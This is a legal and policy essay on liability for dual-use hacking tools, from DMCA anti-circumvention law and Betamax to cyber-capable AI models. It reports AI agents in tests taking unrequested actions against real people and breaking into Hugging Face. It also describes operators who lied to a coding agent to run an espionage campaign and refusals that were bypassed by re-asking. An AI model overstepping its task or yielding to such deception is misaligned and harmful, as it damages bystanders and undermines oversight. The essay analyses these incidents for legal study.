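# Liability for distributing dual-use hacking capabilities, from circumvention tools to cyber-capable AI models

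## Who answers for a tool that can both attack and defend

Distributor liability is the legal responsibility of a maker or supplier for harm that other people do with what it supplied. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is rarely liable for its misuse. Liability is harder to assign for a dual-use tool, in which the same function serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Much of the software that security professionals rely on is dual-use. Legislators and courts have argued since the 1990s about when suppliers of such software should answer for its misuse. By 2026 the argument had extended to developers of AI models that can break into computers.

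A program that proves a flaw is exploitable can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a hospital's security team scans its network and finds 900 known flaws, far more than it can repair this month. Many are harmless in practice because some other setting prevents an attacker from using them. The team runs a second program that tries to exploit each flaw and, where it succeeds, opens a command line on the target machine. It succeeds on a dozen, so the team knows to repair those first. An attacker who runs the same program against the hospital gets the same dozen command lines and, through them, access to its network.

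*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) names Nessus, which scans for flaws, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), as standard dual-use products. Companies hire penetration testers to break in with such tools before criminals do. The paper also describes an ongoing dispute over release. Some practitioners want tools and flaws published to force defenders to act, while vendors prefer private notice and time to write a patch.

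The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), distinguishes a security tester from an intruder by whether they have permission. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, a person commits the basic offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers any machine that affects interstate or foreign commerce, which includes nearly everything online. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the intruder acted for financial gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or took information worth more than $5,000. Wording that makes an intrusion unlawful only when the system's owner has not permitted it is called an authorization element. Someone who only wrote or sold the program has not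 accessed a computer, so holding them liable requires another rule unless they conspired with the intruder or knowingly helped.

### Three events that look alike

Headlines about "AI hacking" cover at least three different events.

In one kind of case, a stranger misuses a released tool. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the best-known AI example, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose the targets and told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and the operators got into a small number of them.

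Some suppliers operate the tool themselves instead of distributing it. Amazon's cloud business, for example, began selling automated penetration testing as a service in March 2026. If such a supplier enters the wrong address and its software breaks into a bystander's server, the supplier is the intruder, and the ordinary rules on intrusion and negligence apply to it directly.

A supplier's own AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, can also do harm that nobody asked for. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, after it gave agents internet access during a cyber test to mirror what a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. AISI paused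 its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. OpenAI had disclosed a comparable case in July 2026, in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

Developers already plan separately for misuse and for harm a model causes unprompted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as two pathways to severe harm, and it considers such actions a danger inside the company as well as after release.

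Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the unprompted case is a separate kind of event. They object to the phrase "gone rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off safeguards and poorly isolated the test environment. On their view, the supplier has operated its tool carelessly. Happe and colleagues put more weight on the agents, whose choices vary from run to run and are hard to explain afterwards, which makes it very hard to establish who intended what. The disagreement has practical consequences, since an offence that requires intentional access is hard to apply when the operator did not intend any.

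### Five legal routes to a supplier

The bluntest approach is to ban the tool. Since 1998, US copyright law has banned trade in certain tools for breaking copy protection, and a supplier breaks that law even if no buyer ever copies a film. Such bans usually rest on a purpose test, which covers a tool only if its maker designed or marketed it for the forbidden act, or if it has little other use.

Secondary liability makes a supplier answer for a wrong that a user has committed, so there is no claim unless the user has done wrong. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026) the US Supreme Court held that an internet provider is contributorily liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the case, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*,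 that intent can be shown only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

A legislature can also make supply itself a crime when the supplier has a guilty mind. The CFAA has a narrow offence of this type, which covers trafficking in passwords or similar information knowingly and with intent to defraud. Britain and Germany have gone further and criminalised some dealings in hacking software.

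A supplier whose tool requires an export licence needs government approval before sending it abroad, and sometimes before sharing it with a foreign national at home. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a pact among arms-exporting states, added "intrusion software" to their control list, meaning software built to evade or defeat a device's protections and extract data or alter how it runs. In June 2026 the US government applied its export powers to two of Anthropic's AI models.

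Finally, victims can sue for compensation. Negligence requires proof that the supplier failed to take reasonable care. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, for instance in its design or warnings. Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they caused, however careful they were. The CFAA lets victims sue violators, but not for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, so those claims must rest on other law.

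A ban, a supply offence or a licence requirement can apply before anyone is hurt, whereas secondary liability and damages claims arise only after the harm.

### What the supplier must have known

Most of these routes have a mental element, meaning that liability depends on what a person intended, knew, risked or overlooked. The US Supreme Court described the standard hierarchy of mental states in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The table lists the Court's definitions, with strict liability added at the bottom, and applies each level to an imaginary seller of the exploit program.

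| Level | Definition | The seller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (intent) | Consciously desires the result | Sells the program so that buyers will rob banks |
| Knowledge | Is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no wish to see a robbery, but a buyer has named the bank and the date |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read complaints that many buyers are thieves, and goes on selling without checks |
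| Negligence ("should have known") | Is unaware of a substantial risk, but should be aware | Never looked at who was buying, when a careful firm would have |
| Strict liability | No state of mind required | Checked every buyer with care, and one robbed a bank anyway |

In Counterman, a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them menacing, to a singer he had never met. The Court had to decide whether Colorado must prove that he understood how they would come across, and it required at least recklessness. It reasoned that people who cannot tell exactly where a legal line runs stay well clear of it, and so give up lawful conduct. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces that effect, but it also lets some guilty people go because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. The Court said that each stricter mental-state requirement lets more guilty people go, and presumably each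 adds less protection for lawful conduct. This reasoning extends fairly naturally to the author of a legitimate scanner, though the Court was ruling on speech and did not draw the analogy.

Under the CFAA's damage offences, the maximum sentence depends heavily on the offender's mental state. A first offender who knowingly transmits code and intentionally damages a computer faces up to ten years if the harm is serious enough, such as a loss of $5,000. Someone who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes harm that serious faces up to five. Someone who intentionally breaks in but causes damage without even being reckless faces up to one.

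The lower rungs are hardest to apply to AI agents, because those rungs depend on what a supplier could have foreseen. In a thought experiment by Happe and colleagues, a toolmaker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best available safeguards to keep it within the systems it has permission to attack. The user later swaps in a newer model, which gets around the safeguards in a way no one could have anticipated. The toolmaker helped to cause the damage, but Happe and colleagues think the basis for blame is weak. They contrast this view with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone who causally contributed, whatever they intended. A negligence rule would probably not hold this toolmaker liable, but a strict liability rule would.

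### Hosted models and open-weight release

How much a supplier can learn about a model's use, and what it can do in response, depends heavily on how people get access to the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

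According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that hosts its model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Once the developer releases the weights, it permanently loses these options. The released model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because they could get past its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again.

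Open weights also have advantages for defenders. An organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to a task, and count on it staying the same. It is also cheap. By AISI's figures, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with either of two hosted Anthropic models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Users can also get around the controls on hosted models, as the 2025 espionage group did by lying about its purpose. Happe and colleagues add that gatekeepers can shut out legitimate users unfairly, and that the hardware needed for the larger open models keeps many people from running them.

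How a model is released affects the mental element of liability, meaning what the developer knew or intended. A developer that hosts its model can learn that a particular customer is attacking a particular target and can stop it, while a publisher of open weights will usually find out afterwards, if at all.

### What cyber-capable models could do by late 2026

A cyber-capable model is one that can find or exploit software flaws or carry out steps of an intrusion. AISI measures this partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

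That range was soon too easy. For its successor, Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the defences and planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched the cyber safeguards off, so these figures measure the model's ability, and a member of the public would find it harder to get the same results.

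OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top "Elite" class.

Open-weight models trail hosted ones by some months. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November performed about as well as a hosted Anthropic model from June. Neither model finished AISI's hardest cyber range.

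Criminals are using the technology too. Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 case, JadePuffer, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI-run campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not gain access where basic security was sound. Zero Energy, a network AISI built to follow many defensive best practices, makes that claim hard to maintain for the strongest models without safeguards.

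Defenders have gained a good deal from the same ability. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 of the fixes in a single release. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used in billions of devices, received a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports and stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Somebody still has to write, check and install each repair, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short run, though they think wider access to testing may help defenders in time.

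## The US ban on tools for breaking copy protection

Congress enacted the ban on circumvention tools, with its purpose test, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act added section 1201 to the copyright statute, and that section also forbids breaking the digital locks on films, music, books and programs. *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, attributes the law mainly to the spread of computers and the internet, which let anyone make and distribute accurate copies. Publishers wanted to protect their works with encryption. But once one person writes and gives away a program that opens a lock, the lock no longer protects the work, and a law aimed only at copying would have left publishers to pursue each user separately.

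### The act and the tool

The text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* first prohibits the act of circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting, bypassing, removing or otherwise defeating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs information or a process authorised by the owner to access the work. The Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives as examples decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password on a music service.

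Congress treated locks that control access to a work differently from locks that control copying. Some copying is lawful without permission under fair use, the US doctrine that protects uses such as criticism, teaching and research. So Congress left people free to break copying locks themselves, and ordinary copyright law decides whether the copying that follows is lawful. Congress did not give the same freedom to people who supply tools for breaking those locks.

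| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the lock yourself | Banned, with exemptions | Not banned, though the copying may infringe |
| Supplying a tool that breaks it | Banned | Banned |

The two supply bans apply to anyone who makes, imports, offers to the public, provides or otherwise traffics in a technology, product, service or component that meets any one of three tests:

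- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than circumventing;
- the supplier markets it for circumventing, or knowingly works with someone who does.

A general debugging program, which engineers use to watch other software run, passes all three tests even though a skilled user could defeat a copy lock with it. If the same program were marketed as a DVD copier, it would fail the third test.

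Anyone injured by a violation can sue and, instead of proving losses, claim between $200 and $2,500 for each tool supplied. A judge can reduce the award if the supplier had no reason to think it was breaking the law. The criminal offence is narrower because prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial or private financial gain. A first conviction carries up to five years in prison.

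### What the purpose test leaves out

The tests all concern circumvention, not infringement. Suppose a programmer sells software that decrypts DVDs so that film lecturers can show short clips in class. Even if every customer is a lecturer and every clip is fair use, the programmer has still designed the software primarily to circumvent, and a studio can win without showing that anyone copied a film unlawfully.

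Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but courts have mostly held that this does not protect suppliers of circumvention tools, because supplying the tool is a separate wrong. The House committee behind the bill intended this. Its report, quoted in Weinberg's study of the law, *Unbalanced Interests* (2026), describes the new claims as "separate from, and cumulative to" those that copyright owners already had. Suppliers also cannot rely on the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses from liability for their buyers' infringement.

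So a dual-use tool may be lawful under this test only if it does something of commercial value besides circumventing copy protection. A tool that only circumvents, as much security software does, is unlawful even if people have many lawful reasons for wanting it.

### DVDs and the argument that code is speech

The leading case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, concerned DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption on DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it in 1999 with two people he knew online, after they reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player program. He said he wanted to play discs on Linux computers, for which no licensed player existed. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, after he posted the code on the magazine's website with an article about it.

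In 2001, the federal appeals court in New York agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covers computer code, because code can convey information to people who read it. An appeals court in Ohio had taken a similar view the year before in a case about encryption exports. But the New York court held that code also has a function. Someone who cannot read DeCSS can still click on it and decrypt a film, much as anyone can turn a skeleton key. Because Congress had targeted that function and not the ideas the code expressed, the court applied the more lenient standard for laws that affect speech only incidentally. It upheld the ban, and Corley had to take the program down.

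He also argued that the ban made fair use of DVDs impossible. The judges answered that fair use has never guaranteed the best available copy, and that a critic who wanted a clip could film the screen.

The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, handled links to other sites that hosted DeCSS more cautiously. He feared that people would stop linking to anything doubtful, so he required clear and convincing evidence that whoever posted the link knew the program was there, knew it was unlawful, and linked in order to spread it. Section 1201 contains no such requirement of knowledge or purpose for linking. Kaplan added it to protect speech, reasoning much as the Supreme Court later did in *Counterman*.

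Later challenges to the ban itself have also failed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the engineer Andrew Huang brought a First Amendment suit in 2016. During the case, the government conceded that section 1201 would not stop Green from publishing an academic book on how to do security research. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the broader claim because the plaintiffs had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to justify striking the law down.

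The skeleton-key reasoning would carry over easily to exploit code, which also works for people who cannot read it. The case for First Amendment protection is harder to make for model weights, because almost nobody learns anything by reading billions of numerical parameters, and the weights are therefore nearly all function.

### An acquittal and a warning letter

Elcomsoft, a Russian firm, was the first company to face a criminal trial under the act. It sold a program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's electronic books. Buyers could use it to print a book they owned, have a computer read it aloud, or make pirate copies. In July 2001 the FBI arrested one of its programmers, Dmitry Sklyarov, after he spoke about the locks' weaknesses at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He spent about three weeks in jail. Adobe, which had made the complaint, soon called for his release, and prosecutors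 later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony.

Before the trial, the judge ruled that Congress had banned the tools whether the copying they enabled was lawful or not. Elcomsoft's remaining defence was its state of mind. The judge told the jury that wilfulness meant knowing that the conduct was illegal, and in December 2002 the jury acquitted the company. Jurors told reporters afterwards that they thought the product broke the law but that the company had not meant to break it.

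On one view, the mental element worked as it should, because it kept a firm that misunderstood a new and confusing foreign law from being convicted. It did less for Sklyarov, who had already been arrested and jailed. Prosecutors do not have to prove the mental element until trial, so it gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to fly to a conference.

At about the same time, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, faced a possible civil claim under the law. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an alliance of music and technology companies, published recordings with inaudible watermarks and invited the public to remove the watermarks. Felten and his colleagues did so, passed up the prize, which required confidentiality, and wrote a paper. In April 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned them by letter that publishing the paper could expose them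 to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew it from a conference.

Felten sued for a ruling that he could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue, and his team presented the paper at another conference that August, four months late. The judge then dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute to decide. The court never decided whether the researchers had been at risk, so the case set no precedent for other researchers who received such letters.

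Researchers also withheld or delayed findings because of the law without receiving a letter. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced in 2001 that he had broken a video-protection system made by Intel but would not publish, because he feared liability when he travelled to the United States. In 2005 Felten and a student, Alex Halderman, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs installed itself deep in customers' computers and opened them to attack. They spent weeks consulting lawyers before disclosing this, and another researcher went public in the meantime.

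It is hard to say how much research the law has suppressed. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were asking for an exemption, and no academic appears to have lost a section 1201 case over published security work. Weinberg counters that nobody can count projects that never began. I think the Sony case is the weakest evidence that the law "chilled" research but the strongest evidence that it caused harm, because the delay lasted only weeks but customers' machines were exposed throughout.

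### Garage doors and printer cartridges

Manufacturers soon used section 1201 for purposes that had little to do with piracy. Most electronic products contain copyrighted software, so a company that puts a digital lock between its software and a rival's accessory can argue that the accessory illegally circumvents the lock.

Chamberlain sold garage-door openers whose software accepted a new code at each press of the remote. Skylink sold a cheaper universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain sued under the access-tool ban, and in 2004 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, ruled against it. The court reasoned that homeowners who had bought the opener were entitled to use its software. It worried that under Chamberlain's theory, any manufacturer could control what customers used with a product by adding a little copyrighted text and trivially encrypting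 it. It held that a plaintiff must show a reasonable relationship between the access the tool gives and a right that copyright protects, so the ban does not cover a tool that neither infringes nor helps others infringe.

Lexmark's printers checked for a chip on each toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that let refilled cartridges pass the check. In February 2003 a trial court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips. In October 2004 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati lifted the order because the check did not control access to the printer's software, which anyone who owned the printer could read straight from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door.

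Both defendants won, but they might have lost against a better-designed lock or in a different court. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played the game *World of Warcraft* automatically, the appeals court for the western states rejected the Federal Circuit's approach. It found nothing in the statute's text that requires access-control claims to relate to infringement. A supplier's risk of liability therefore still depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

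### Exemptions written into the statute

Congress foresaw some of the problems section 1201 would cause researchers and wrote permanent exemptions into it. Three of them matter for security work, and each allows some tools as well as some acts of circumvention.

The reverse-engineering exemption lets a person who lawfully has a program bypass its copy protection to find out how to make an independently created program work with it. The person may also build and share tools, but solely for that purpose. Corley invoked the exemption, arguing that Linux had no DVD player. Kaplan rejected this defense, partly because DeCSS also ran on Windows and partly because Corley had not done any reverse engineering himself.

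Encryption research has an exemption with more conditions. The researcher must have obtained the work lawfully, must need to break the copy protection to do the research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission. A court then considers whether the researcher is trained or employed in the field, whether the researcher shared the findings in a way that advanced knowledge or helped infringers, and whether the copyright owner received notice. The researcher may share a tool with collaborators and with people verifying the result, but the exemption does not extend to posting it publicly.

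The security-testing exemption requires the tester to have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The test must also not break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A tester may make and distribute tools for the sole purpose of such testing, provided the tools do not otherwise violate the access-tool ban. This condition removes much of the exemption's value to suppliers, who want it because their tools might violate the ban.

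These provisions suit a consultant with a signed contract better than an independent researcher who suspects a flaw in a thermostat. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress relax the permission requirements and clarify or drop the lists of factors.

### Three-yearly exemptions, for the act alone

Congress created a rulemaking process for other exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, can exempt classes of works from the ban on the act of circumvention. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes this process as a "fail-safe" to protect lawful uses. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm those uses over the next three years, and each exemption expires after that period unless someone petitions again.

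The exemptions cannot cover the supply of tools. They lift only the ban on circumventing access controls, and Congress specified that nobody may use one as a defence to any other part of the copyright statute. Film lecturers, for example, may decrypt DVDs for short teaching clips, but no exemption covers a company that sells them a decryption program. The lecturers must write their own program or get one from a supplier who is probably breaking the law. Weinberg suspects that the supply bans burden the public more than the ban on circumvention does, because people without technical skill cannot use their exemptions.

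Security researchers are better placed than lecturers because many can write their own tools. Their exemption began in 2015 and covered only listed devices, including cars and consumer products. The 2018 version dropped the list, and the 2021 version dropped a condition that the research break no other law, although researchers remain liable under other laws. The current version covers good-faith testing of software on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the owner's permission. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public, and the researcher must use the findings primarily to improve security.

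The scheme's best drafting choice is to require permission from a system's owner rather than its manufacturer. A researcher can buy a router and take it apart without asking the manufacturer, who may prefer that nobody look, but needs a hospital's agreement to test its live network.

Getting and keeping exemptions takes a great deal of work. Weinberg counted 96 organisations and individuals in the round that ended in 2024, who filed more than 1,000 pages. Most had no financial stake in the outcome, and law school clinics represented many of them free of charge. The Office has made renewals easier since 2018, but the wording of an exemption can still confuse the people who rely on it. An exemption for researchers who analyse large collections of text allowed sharing for "collaboration". One such researcher, Mark Algee-Hewitt, told the Office that his team could not tell what the word covered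 and had been "exceptionally cautious" about sharing anything.

### The AI research request of 2024

In the same round, the Office made its first decision on research into AI models. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI platforms. Supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which included research on discriminatory, infringing and otherwise harmful output. Licensors of DVD and Blu-ray encryption objected that the wording had no limits and could cover disc players.

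In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register refused the exemption even though she found that all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers if they needed the defence. The obstacles they described were suspended accounts, limits on the number of requests, and safeguards that blocked certain answers, all on models that companies host. An exemption would not oblige a company to reopen an account. The Register also concluded, on the evidence before her, that the researchers were not circumventing anything as section 1201 defines it.

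The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing for the researchers' side, concluded from this that prompts that get a model past its guardrails do not by themselves violate section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after a ban or evading a rate limit. Researchers threatened with a DMCA suit over those techniques can now cite an official document, but they do not have a safe harbor. The Center warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains unlawful, and that other hacking laws still apply.

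The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these rules, read the ban more broadly than the Register of Copyrights did and thought that some prompts might count as circumvention. According to the Federal Register, it credited academics who described a "chilling effect" and supported an exemption that would have required neither a lawfully acquired device nor the operator's permission. The Register of Copyrights' narrower reading probably helps researchers more than it seems to, because a technique outside the ban doesn't need an exemption that must be renewed every three years. However, a court could disagree with that reading.

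The researchers also submitted a study that found independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, because testers of those models did not risk having their accounts closed.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 renewal petitions for the next round of exemptions. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists one for good-faith security research among them. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents contested that exemption, and it must now go through the full process. A federal appeals court had upheld it in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. Supporters of new or contested exemptions must file their first comments by 7 December 2026, and the new exemptions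 will run from October 2027.

### Whom the ban stopped

Defenders of section 1201 argue that studios and publishers would not have released valuable works in digital form if shops could openly sell programs that unlocked them. Films on disc, and later streaming, did grow into large businesses under the law, and streaming services still depend on encryption. Recorded music fits the argument less well, because by 2009 the major labels had agreed to sell downloads without copy protection on Apple's store, which continued to sell them.

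Shira Perlmutter, who ran the 2024 rulemaking as Register of Copyrights, has defended the process as flexible while calling some of the section's provisions outmoded (Tushnet 2026, *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act, Stanford Law School*).

The bans on supplying these tools have worked best against companies that can be located and have assets to lose. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops, lost in court in 2004 and closed that year. RealNetworks, a large software firm, released a more cautious product that locked each copy to the buyer's computers, but a judge blocked it in 2009. The studios did not have to identify any customer who had pirated a film in either case, which made the cases far cheaper to bring than suits against users.

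Free code has been much harder to stop. Copies of DeCSS spread faster than the studios could send letters demanding their removal, and French developers have distributed a successor for years as part of a popular free video player. When Nintendo sued the makers of Yuzu, a program that ran its console games on other machines, they agreed in 2024 to pay $2.4 million and withdraw it. Other programmers put up copies of the code within days. Similarly, a court could punish the developer of an open-weight model for releasing it but could not undo the release.

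Weinberg's figures suggest that the ban on the act of breaking copy protection has brought little benefit for the burden it imposes. Plaintiffs filed 34 suits that included a claim under this ban while the previous set of exemptions was in force. Only 12 came close to the law's original purpose, and all 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement. Suits with little connection to that purpose included an inheritance dispute and a dispute between bakery websites. The count excludes cases brought only under the bans on supplying tools, so it can't show whether those bans were worthwhile.

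The design test is the most dangerous part of section 1201 to copy into a law on hacking tools. Exploit programs exist to defeat protections, so a ban on tools "primarily designed" to do so would catch Metasploit along with the software that criminals sell one another. The marketing test separates the two better, because a firm that sells to hospitals and a gang that sells to extortionists advertise differently. But it is easy to evade, since a supplier who knows what its buyers are doing can leave that out of its advertising.

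## Copyright liability for dual-use products, from Betamax to Cox

Ordinary copyright law does not ban tools, and the US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for copying that somebody else does. Judges created that liability. Its most important form for toolmakers is contributory infringement, which makes a supplier share responsibility for a customer's copying. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about how much the supplier must do or know to be liable.

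In 1911 the Supreme Court heard a case against Kalem, a company that had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the reels to wholesalers, whose customers showed them. The Court compared Kalem with a liquor seller, who does not become an accomplice merely by knowing or supposing that a buyer intends something unlawful (excerpted in Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Kalem still lost because its advertisements had promoted the reels as a way to put the story on screen.

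### Home taping

Sony began selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder, in the mid-1970s. Universal and Disney owned many of the programmes that people were taping, and in 1976 they sued Sony for supplying the recorders. Surveys by both sides showed that most owners recorded a broadcast to watch it later, a practice the courts called time-shifting. The federal appeals court in California considered this infringement and held Sony liable, but the Supreme Court reversed in January 1984 by five votes to four.

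In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, Justice Stevens (1984) borrowed a rule from patent law. A patent owner can sue someone who sells a part made specially for infringing the patent, but cannot stop the sale of an ordinary article that also has lawful uses, because that would give the owner control over goods the patent does not cover. Stevens thought copyright should not give two film studios control over the sale of video recorders either. Selling copying equipment is therefore not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

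The Betamax had two noninfringing uses. Some programme owners, including sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind viewers taping their broadcasts. Time-shifting without permission was also lawful, as fair use, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

Sony knew in a general way that some customers would copy unlawfully, as does every maker of a copying machine. Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for treating a sale made with that knowledge as fault. The four dissenters would have looked at how people actually used the product and allowed liability if virtually all of the use infringed. Their test would be difficult to apply to an exploit program, because its criminal users hide and nobody knows how many there are. Under the majority's test, the share of unlawful use does not matter much. The program that the hospital's security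 team used would pass, although a similar program for breaking copy protection would probably fail the design test in section 1201.

### Evidence of inducement

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The film studio MGM and other copyright owners sued, and their statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts still ruled for the software companies. People could also use the programs to share public-domain books or recordings that musicians gave away, and because no central server handled the files, the companies did not learn of particular copies in time to stop them.

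In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower courts had misread the Betamax decision. That decision bars courts from inferring bad intent from the product alone, but they may still consider other evidence of intent. Under the inducement rule, a company that distributes a product and takes active steps to promote infringing uses is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has.

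There was plenty of evidence against both companies. They had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had closed after losing in court, and StreamCast had planned advertisements that presented its program as Napster's replacement. Both companies had helped customers who wrote in with trouble playing copyrighted films, and neither had tried to build a filter for infringing files. Both earned their money from advertising, so heavier use meant more revenue, and most of the use was infringing. The Court said that neither the missing filter nor the business model would have been enough without the other evidence.

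The justices left open whether the software would have passed the Betamax test without evidence of inducement. Six of them wrote or joined separate opinions on the question, and they split three to three. Justice Breyer thought roughly 10% lawful use was enough, since about 9% of the taping in the Betamax case had been done with permission. Justice Ginsburg thought there was too little evidence of lawful use. A toolmaker whose customers are mostly criminals therefore can't be sure how much lawful use it needs to pass the test.

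### An internet provider and 163,148 notices

The next big case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), had Sony's music company on the copyright holders' side. According to the opinion, Cox supplies internet connections to about six million subscribers, and a firm working for the record labels traced illegal uploads to particular connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and after 13 notices it could end a subscription. In that period it ended 32 subscriptions for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings had stopped 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

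A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable, because the company had kept providing internet service to customers it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory liability requires intent. The Court held that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the defendant induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither. Thomas cited the *Ben-Hur*, Betamax and Grokster decisions for the point that knowledge, even combined with a failure to act, is not enough.

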